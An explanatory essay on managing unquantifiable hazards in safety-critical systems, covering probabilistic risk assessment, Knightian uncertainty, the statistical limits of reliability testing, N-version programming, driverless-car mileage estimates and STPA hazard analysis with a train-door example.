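# Risk management for hazards that cannot be quantified in safety-critical systems

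## What it means for a hazard to resist measurement

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include nuclear reactors, airliners, railway signalling and radiotherapy machines. Builders and regulators usually judge whether such a system is safe enough by estimating how often it will do harm and how severe that harm will be. This works well when there is a long record of failures. For some hazards, there is no such record and no other credible way to estimate a frequency, but someone must still decide whether the system can operate.

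### Terms and a worked calculation

A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm, such as a vessel of hot liquid under pressure. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Many analysts multiply the two. This usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Risk* (2007).

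Some equipment failures come from physical deterioration, such as a valve sticking because its spring has corroded. A hundred such valves will stick at different times, so an engineer can count the failures and calculate a rate. Other failures come from systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or training that cause failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. A program that reads pressure in the wrong unit will go wrong every time the faulty code runs, and a backup computer running the same program will go wrong at the same time.

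Uncertainty comes in two kinds. The next throw of a fair die is uncertain because of chance, and studying the die will not help predict it. Whether a die is loaded is an epistemic uncertainty, meaning one that comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that such evidence may still be impractical to obtain.

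Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the standard way to turn failure rates into a risk figure. The analyst lists accident sequences, estimates the frequency of each and adds the frequencies up. Analysts usually lay out the sequences in an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and branches at each protection according to whether it works or fails. In an example with invented numbers, a chemical vessel has an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Cooling fails once in ten years. The shutdown fails on one demand in 100, and the relief valve sticks on one in 20. Once in a thousand years somebody overfills the vessel, and the shutdown cannot detect overfilling.

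| Starting event | Shutdown | Relief valve | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails (0.1 a year) | works (0.99) | not needed | 0.099 | lost production |
| Cooling fails | fails (0.01) | opens (0.95) | 0.00095 | vapour released |
| Cooling fails | fails (0.01) | sticks (0.05) | 0.00005 | vessel bursts |
| Overfilling (0.001 a year) | no help | opens (0.95) | 0.00095 | vapour released |
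| Overfilling | no help | sticks (0.05) | 0.00005 | vessel bursts |

The two bursting sequences have a combined frequency of 0.0001 a year, or one burst in 10,000 years. If a burst would kill four people, the expected toll is 0.0004 deaths a year, which the owner can compare with whatever limit applies.

Multiplying probabilities along a branch is valid only if the second figure still holds once the first protection has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is greater than one in a billion, because a single fire or maintenance mistake can disable them all. In the invented plant, suppose that on one day in every thousand a maintenance crew leaves both protections switched off. Cooling failures on those days add 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 bursts a year,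 which doubles the total, but a reader could not tell from the table that this row is missing.

### Risk and uncertainty since Knight

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction that most later writers start from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs, and his answer depended on distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion hardly varies, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance does the same for owners of buildings by pooling many of them. Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like these. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory has no such proportion to work from, because the situation is close to unique and, Knight argued, one cannot form a group of like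 instances and count how they turned out. He called this uncertainty, and economists still call it Knightian uncertainty.

Knight recognized that the manufacturer does have a feeling about the odds and could write it down as a fraction. Some decision theorists hold that probability can capture every kind of uncertainty, a view that Varshney and Alemzadeh mention but decline to adopt. The dispute matters less for safety decisions than it might seem, because an engineer pressed for betting odds can always name some, but a regulator needs odds that a hostile expert could check against evidence, and sometimes there is none. A hazard is unquantifiable when nobody can defend a probability, or a useful range of probabilities, from the available evidence.

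Knight's manufacturer at least has a fair idea of what might go wrong. In one sentence of his book, Knight also allowed for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, and later writers have given these much more attention. In *Dark Speculation*, a study of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that a new drug that may damage the liver is a comparatively easy case, because doctors know what liver damage looks like and lack only its frequency. When the list of outcomes is itself incomplete, nobody can assign probabilities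 to the outcomes missing from it.

Imagining specific scenarios can reduce the number of hazards that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise in which the American government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such bomb has gone off, and insurers can only guess how often to expect one, but with a written scenario they can at least work out which buildings lie downwind.

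### Why the number may be missing

Rarity is the most familiar reason. Engineers may have plenty of data and still have none on the extremes, where the accidents are. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes the problem for the strength of materials: tests often cannot tell which of two standard statistical curves fits the data, and the curves agree in the middle and part company in the tails. Invented figures show by how much. Suppose that a batch of steel parts has an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. On a gamma curve and on a lognormal curve alike, about 16 parts in 100 are weaker than 90. For parts weaker than 60, the gamma curve gives about 1.5 in a million and the lognormal about 0.2 in a million. That is a sevenfold difference in the one figure that matters to the designer, and a few hundred test pieces would never reveal it. (The arithmetic of testing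 for very rare failures is discouraging in general.)

The failure rate from a systematic fault equals the rate at which its triggering conditions occur. Nobody knows what those conditions are, because an engineer who knew would have removed the fault. A program that misreads pressure units may run correctly for years because the plant has never used the sensor that causes the faulty line of code to run. Its clean record reflects how often operators used that sensor and is weak evidence that the program is correct.

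Other accidents happen in ways nobody foresaw. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including dummies of infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the designs based on the results. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though most of the injuries were minor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers reduced the injuries substantially only after studying real accidents.

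People also adapt to protection. Hansson notes that drivers given better brakes drove faster or braked later, so an estimate of the benefit based on their old habits would have been too high. Burglars and hackers are a harder case because they look for whatever the defence leaves open, and a count of last year's successful attacks reflects only the defence in place at the time.

Finally, evidence becomes outdated. A hospital tests a program for reading chest X-rays on ten thousand of its own images, and then replaces its scanners. The test results are still correct, but only for scanners the hospital no longer uses. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives as a form of epistemic uncertainty. They add that sometimes nobody can find out what the new data will be like, which rules out the usual statistical corrections.

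Disagreement over how to value harm is separate from the difficulty of measuring a hazard. Knight thought it better for two men to lose one eye each than for one man to lose both, and someone could disagree with him while accepting every accident statistic. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft. Both figures are well known, and more data would not settle whether the difference is reasonable. In practice, people confuse disagreements about measurement with disagreements about value, because someone who dislikes a risk assessment's conclusion can dispute either the probabilities or the values.

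### A matter of degree

Hazards are measurable to different degrees. Knight wrote that his types of probability shade into one another, because no two buildings are exactly alike and every business decision has some precedent. Intervals, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", fall between an exact probability and none at all.

Whether an interval is useful depends on the decision. The owner of the chemical vessel might accept no more than one burst in 1,000 years. If the relief valve sticks somewhere between one time in 50 and one time in 10, the calculation gives between one burst in 25,000 years and one in 5,000. The plant meets the owner's limit at either end of that range, so the width of the range does not matter. In a second case, the valve figure is firm but the shutdown runs on new software. The software might fail once in 10,000 demands, or it might contain a fault that makes it fail every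 time cooling is lost, so the calculation gives anywhere between roughly one burst in 20,000 years and one in 200. The owner's limit falls inside this range, so the owner cannot decide from the calculation whether to run the plant. For the hazards that most resist measurement, even the ends of the interval are guesses.

A hazard can move along this scale. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati give the example of general-purpose AI models, which are trained broadly enough to perform many different tasks, including ones their developers did not plan. It is easy to foresee that somebody will trick such a model into writing malicious software, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to assign this a probability before the model is widely used. Afterwards, there are presumably incidents to count, at least until the model or its users change.

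### Where the gaps fall in risk management

Risk management is the routine organisations use to deal with hazards. Standards differ in the details, but in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a common sequence. An organisation first sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces any risk that is too high. Monitoring continues throughout.

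Unimagined accidents are missed at identification, and later care cannot make up for the omission, since nobody analyses or guards against a sequence that is not on the list. Rarity makes analysis difficult and weakens monitoring, because ten years without a burst are to be expected both from a plant that bursts once in 10,000 years and from one that bursts once in 200. Systematic faults undermine both analysis and the most natural way to reduce risk, which is to install a second copy. Adaptation undoes risk reduction because the safeguard changes the behaviour that its designers took as given. Stale evidence is mainly a problem for monitoring, since someone has to notice that conditions have changed and restart the risk management process.

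*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Any hazard without a figure for its risk makes this hard to judge, because there is nothing to compare with that level. The book also notes that counting breakdowns would miss some harms, since a system may work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm when it meets a situation beyond its capabilities. Car makers have a separate standard for harm of this kind.

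### Reducing uncertainty as well as risk

Engineers were coping with such gaps long before PRA existed. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups. Inherently safe design removes the hazard altogether, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. Safety reserves make a structure stronger than the expected load requires. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it breaks down, as when a train stops if the driver lets go of the handle. Procedural safeguards are measures such as training and audits. Möller and Hansson argue that separating risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of these practices easier to understand. They take safety to mean reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty attached to outcomes bad enough to count as harm, a definition that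 Varshney and Alemzadeh adopt for machine learning.

Hansson had made the case earlier with an imaginary ship. A builder offers a design that is practically unsinkable, and a risk analysis confirms it. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, so the analyst recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong and the result may then be disastrous. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because of a similar belief about its watertight compartments.

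Even a small chance that an analysis is wrong can outweigh the risk it calculates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion per voyage. If one such analysis in 10,000 overlooks something that makes the true chance one in 1,000, those cases alone contribute one sinking in ten million voyages, a hundred times the official figure. A defender of PRA can answer that the chance of error is just another probability, which the analyst should have included. But the one in 10,000 here is invented, and for a novel design there are seldom enough similar analyses to estimate how often they are wrong. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

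Another objection is that passengers want fewer deaths, and reducing uncertainty is a goal for scientists. Hansson partly agrees, but replies that the less uncertain of two designs keeps the possible risk within narrower bounds, which has some value for the people aboard. His argument is weaker on how many precautions to take. Any calculation might be wrong, so the same reasoning would support adding a second set of lifeboats, and then a third. Hansson gives no rule for when to stop and leaves that to the engineer's judgment.

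## Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

An engineer who wants to know how often a system fails can run it and count the failures. This works well for a system that may fail once in a thousand hours, but some requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the best-known one: critical equipment on an airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The figure is less extravagant than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure, and every aircraft has many critical systems. (Aviation regulators leave software faults out of the figure and rely on development standards for them.)

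### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT), which is about 5 per cent when rT equals 3. If the system runs for T hours without failing, either its failure rate is below 3/T or the tester has seen something that happens less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe this as 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/T.

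By this rule, 3,000 hours without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000 hours. Supporting a rate below one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time but not the total hours of testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lists the same three billion hours for its most demanding grade, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) note in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

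Daniels and Tudor doubt that even this much testing would be enough, because software may not have a constant failure rate. They imagine a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Running a million copies for one hour each could miss both faults, although it would count as a million hours under the rule.

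Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, defends the use of failure rates for software. He argues that even systematic faults cause failures at random, because nobody can predict when the input that triggers a fault will next arrive. This argument is convincing when inputs vary unpredictably and the test inputs resemble those in real use. It is less convincing for failures triggered by counters or calendars, which occur at predictable times.

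### Butler and Finelli's test durations

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examines whether any statistical method could overcome the limit. They modelled a control program that receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Ktp). The rule of three is derived from this same exponential form.

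Butler and Finelli set a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one copy of the system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and they say budgets rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

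Testers can repair bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the program's improvement, but demonstrating a very low failure rate this way would still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from Nagel and Skrivan, who had removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 for the first bug to 0.0008 for the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the figures implies that each bug causes failures about a quarter as often as the one before. A flight program handling ten inputs a second would need a failure probability below about three in a million billion per input. On this trend, the program would reach that level after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The estimates for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All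 six estimates are optimistic, since nobody knows whether the line stays straight so far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the failure records of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. Testers find and repair frequent faults early, leaving faults that hardly ever appear. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

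Any repair may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat a repaired program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last repair. Daniels and Tudor would likewise restart the count after any other software change, unless the developer can justify keeping the old evidence.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. Such a system has few chances to fail in ten hours, and a computer may be able to test it much faster than real time. The table gives the expected time to the first failure for the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second.

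| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

This does not help with flight controls, which need at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

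### Predicting from a clean record

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but passengers care more about whether the system will survive the next flight. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that it will. An observer starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and revises it with evidence. To represent an observer with no idea of the rate, they used a prior that favours no rate over any other. After T hours without a failure, this observer should put the system's probability of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t).

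When t equals T, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how they built the system. They therefore calculated how confident an observer must be before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, the observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. To do so, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all of the confidence came from what the observer believed beforehand.

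A good record with earlier products is one possible source. If a development method has succeeded on every one of n products, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability of success on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have met the target.

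### Why separately written programs fail together

A backup computer running the same program as the main one has the same software faults, but a program written by different people might not. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism accepts the answer given by the majority of the programs.

Assuming that versions of a program fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed to support a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. A tester could support that rate with three million clean runs, which take five weeks. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly once in 100 million hours. A few weeks of testing would then support a claim that would take tens of thousands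 of years to test directly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, without assuming independence, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through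 several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

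Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible orders of the points when checking whether three points lie on a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities, so they had not spread within just one.

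Programs can fail together even when their programmers work separately and make no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that one input in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or a hundred times as many.

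The experiment was limited because most of the programmers had little professional experience and none of the programs was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that their most experienced real-time programmer also produced several of the shared faults. They restrict their conclusion to the one application they studied, and they do not claim that N-version programming is useless. Daniels and Tudor report a later analysis of the same data by Hatton, in which a majority vote among three versions was between five and nine times as reliable as a single version. The gain is real but much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, and a developer cannot know in advance how large it will be for a new system.

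More experiments cannot show whether versions of a very reliable program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would claim about one failure in three billion hours, a rate 300 times too low. Language models have since made extra versions cheap to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with such versions, but the expense of programmers was not why versions failed together.

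### Targets within reach of testing

Many safety systems have less demanding targets. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only in an emergency, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Littlewood calculates that about 4,600 successful demands in a row give 99 per cent confidence that this probability is below one in 1,000, and about 46,000 give the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000. Engineers can simulate that many emergencies on a test rig.

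One failure in 10,000 demands is closer to one in a billion hours than it looks, because the units are different. If a plant needs its shutdown system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands means one failure in 10,000 years, or about one in 90 million hours. Most of that low hourly rate comes from how rarely the plant needs the system, the same effect Butler and Finelli found for slow systems.

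The British nuclear industry has worked within this range. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines did not allow designers to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. The primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station ran on about 100,000 lines of code, and its original target was one in 10,000. Littlewood reports that the evidence included intensive testing and a very large computer-aided analysis of the code, but the tests did not reflect the mix of demands the plant would make, and some of the most complex code could not be analysed. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety argument found that this was enough. Statistical testing of the kind Littlewood describes was done after licensing.

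Sizewell B also had a much simpler secondary system, hard-wired and free of software. Littlewood suggests that such a pair can support a stronger reliability claim if the secondary is simple enough for engineers to prove that its design contains no faults. Suppose they allow one chance in 100 that the proof is wrong, and the complex primary fails on one demand in 10,000. If these two possibilities are independent, and a faulty secondary is assumed to fail whenever the primary does, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. This still requires an assumption of independence, but a more plausible one than Knight and Leveson refuted, because it concerns whether a simple design is perfect rather than whether two complex programs fail on different inputs. The calculation covers only design faults, and a hard-wired system can still wear out.

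Faster computers let testing establish lower failure rates for small programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, states that 4.61 million successful tests are needed to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a program fails no more than once in a million demands. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm already in service, running 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. But the tests must follow the pattern of real use, the test hardware must behave like the real hardware, and millions of answers must be checked automatically. Even then, a program can pass every test and still be dangerous if its specification is wrong.

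### Driverless cars

A car, unlike a shutdown system, is exposed to danger whenever it is moving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

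Cars that sometimes kill people need far more test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Smaller improvements take longer to demonstrate, and a 5 per cent improvement would require 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes in the meantime. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and has since fallen.

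Less severe harms are easier to measure because they are more common. The same fleet would need two months without an injury to support a claim that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and one month without a crash to support the same claim about reported crashes. Neither result would establish the death rate, since a car might have few minor collisions and still make rare, fatal mistakes.

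The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, driving 275 million miles would take about six and a half weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has, in effect, already put them into service, and other road users are part of the test.

### Adding prior belief conservatively

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a manufacturer usually knows more. For example, engineers may have thoroughly verified a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can take account of such knowledge, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient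 probability curve instead, and when a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the death rate is below this figure". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor bases the claim on the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

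In Zhao and colleagues' example, a manufacturer aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 90 per cent chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10 per cent chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. A barely unacceptable car is the hardest to rule out, because a much more dangerous one would soon crash.

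The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 2.11. If g is the death rate per mile at the goal and h is the human rate, then n miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((h − g)n). This factor reaches 2.11 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident starts at 1 to 9, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

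Ninety per cent confidence that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a lot to assume before road testing. The method is easier to use when the target is lower. For a vehicle on a farm or an industrial site, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the assessor is 90 per cent confident before testing that it fails less than once in 10,000 miles. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles then support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 miles, where the rule of three would require 3,000. In both examples, however, no amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

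More cautious assumptions can also greatly increase the testing required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors who want about 99 per cent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. One treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely, and needs 4,602 demands without a failure. The other accepts only what this uniform prior implies about three broad ranges of failure probability, and needs 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With some sets of partial beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure is enough to reach the target.

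The method is conservative only about the prior. These calculations still assume that the failure rate is constant and that the result of each mile or demand is independent of the others. Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, further successes can reduce the confidence a cautious assessor can justify. The worst prior also depends on the claim, and Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one claim to assess another may be too optimistic.

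Prior belief can still make it possible for a system to enter service before the evidence is complete. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while flight tests before certification might supply about 1,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This is more achievable than proving safety for the type's whole service life at once, but the later evidence comes from flights carrying passengers.

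## Finding and ranking hazards without failure data

A long period of operation and well-founded prior confidence can together put an upper limit on the estimated rate of failures that a tester would recognise. Someone still has to work out beforehand what could go wrong and decide which hazards should get money and attention first. Engineers have reasonably good methods for finding hazards without failure data, but weaker ones for ranking them.

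### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional methods for finding hazards look for component failures that could cause accidents. Bell Laboratories developed one of them, fault tree analysis, in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. An analyst begins with an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst works in the opposite direction, taking each component in turn and determining what would happen if it failed.

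Both can miss accidents in which every component meets its specification. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) gives the example of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator lamp suggested that it was closed. The lamp worked as designed, and it helped persuade the operators that the reactor was not losing coolant. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, workers followed the required procedure for a pressure test and reported success while oil was already seeping into the well. They did not know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading meaningless.

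A fault tree also contains only what the analyst thinks of. Thomas reproduces one for an aircraft collision warning system. It includes the warning never appearing and the air traffic controller dismissing it as false, but not the controller failing to notice it.

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards. It treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a person, program or organisation failed to keep the system within safe limits, whether because a part broke or for one of many other reasons.

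### An automatic train door in four steps

Thomas's later *STPA Introduction* (2020) divides the method into four steps, and his earlier example of a train door shows what each involves.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. With train doors, for example, a passenger might fall out of the train, be hit by a closing door, or be trapped inside during an emergency. The corresponding hazards are a door opening while the train is moving or away from a platform, a door closing on somebody in the doorway, and people being unable to leave in an emergency.

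The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Here a door controller sends commands to open or close the doors, or to stop opening or closing them. To do this safely, it needs correct stored values for whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether the doorway is clear. STPA calls these stored values the process model. A human controller has one too, usually called a mental model.

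In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it; gives it when doing so is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Whether a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances, so Thomas goes through combinations of them systematically. Train motion, emergency and position have two values each, which makes eight combinations, though some can share a row because the position makes no difference.

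| Train | Emergency | Position | If the controller opens the doors | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Hazardous | Not hazardous, if passengers can move to another car |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Safe, unless it acts too late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Safe | Hazardous only if somebody is in the doorway |

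The analyst reverses each hazardous entry to get a requirement, such as that the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving. In the second row, there is a fire on a moving train and passengers cannot reach the next car. Opening the doors and keeping them shut are both dangerous, so no programming of the door controller can make this situation safe. The solution is a connecting door between cars. Thomas shows that a computer can generate the combinations and flag such contradictions, leaving engineers to strike out the harmless entries.

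In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. If the controller closes the doors on a passenger, its process model may have recorded the doorway as clear because a sensor failed, the signal arrived late, or the designers never provided a sensor for that part of the doorway. A 2025 thesis on railway doors, *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement*, found a problem of this kind at stations with a second set of doors along the platform edge. A passenger can stand undetected between the platform doors and the train doors as the train leaves, even when no component has failed.

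### What the method leaves out

None of these steps needs a failure rate. The analyst asks whether a command could be dangerous in given circumstances, regardless of how often those circumstances arise. Thomas also argues that a probability would be of little use for software and requirements, because an engineer who knows that a requirement is wrong should correct it, and one who puts the chance at 20 per cent doesn't know and should find out.

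This is persuasive for the train door, where finding out takes a few hours' work, but less so for a large project with thousands of possible causes and a fixed budget. STPA gives no basis for ranking a door that opens on a moving train above one that opens late in an emergency. The analyst can trace each unsafe action to the losses it might cause and start with the most serious, but this ranks the actions by severity alone. Which actions are listed also depends on the hazards chosen at the start. Thomas's table does not count doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop as hazardous, because he did not list inconvenience as a loss.

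Some evidence suggests that STPA finds flaws that other methods miss. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a trial sponsored by the American aviation regulator. About 20 of the regulator's specialists, with colleagues from European and Brazilian regulators and from NASA, applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard assessments. They found safety-critical flaws that the original teams had overlooked. The organisers also compared the results with problems that had emerged in service but were unknown to both groups. However, the trial was small, its findings came largely from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

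Results also depend on who does the work. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which a talented engineering team applied STPA to an important information system for several years but did not produce what its sponsors expected. An audit then compared the work with a 2025 industry standard for STPA.

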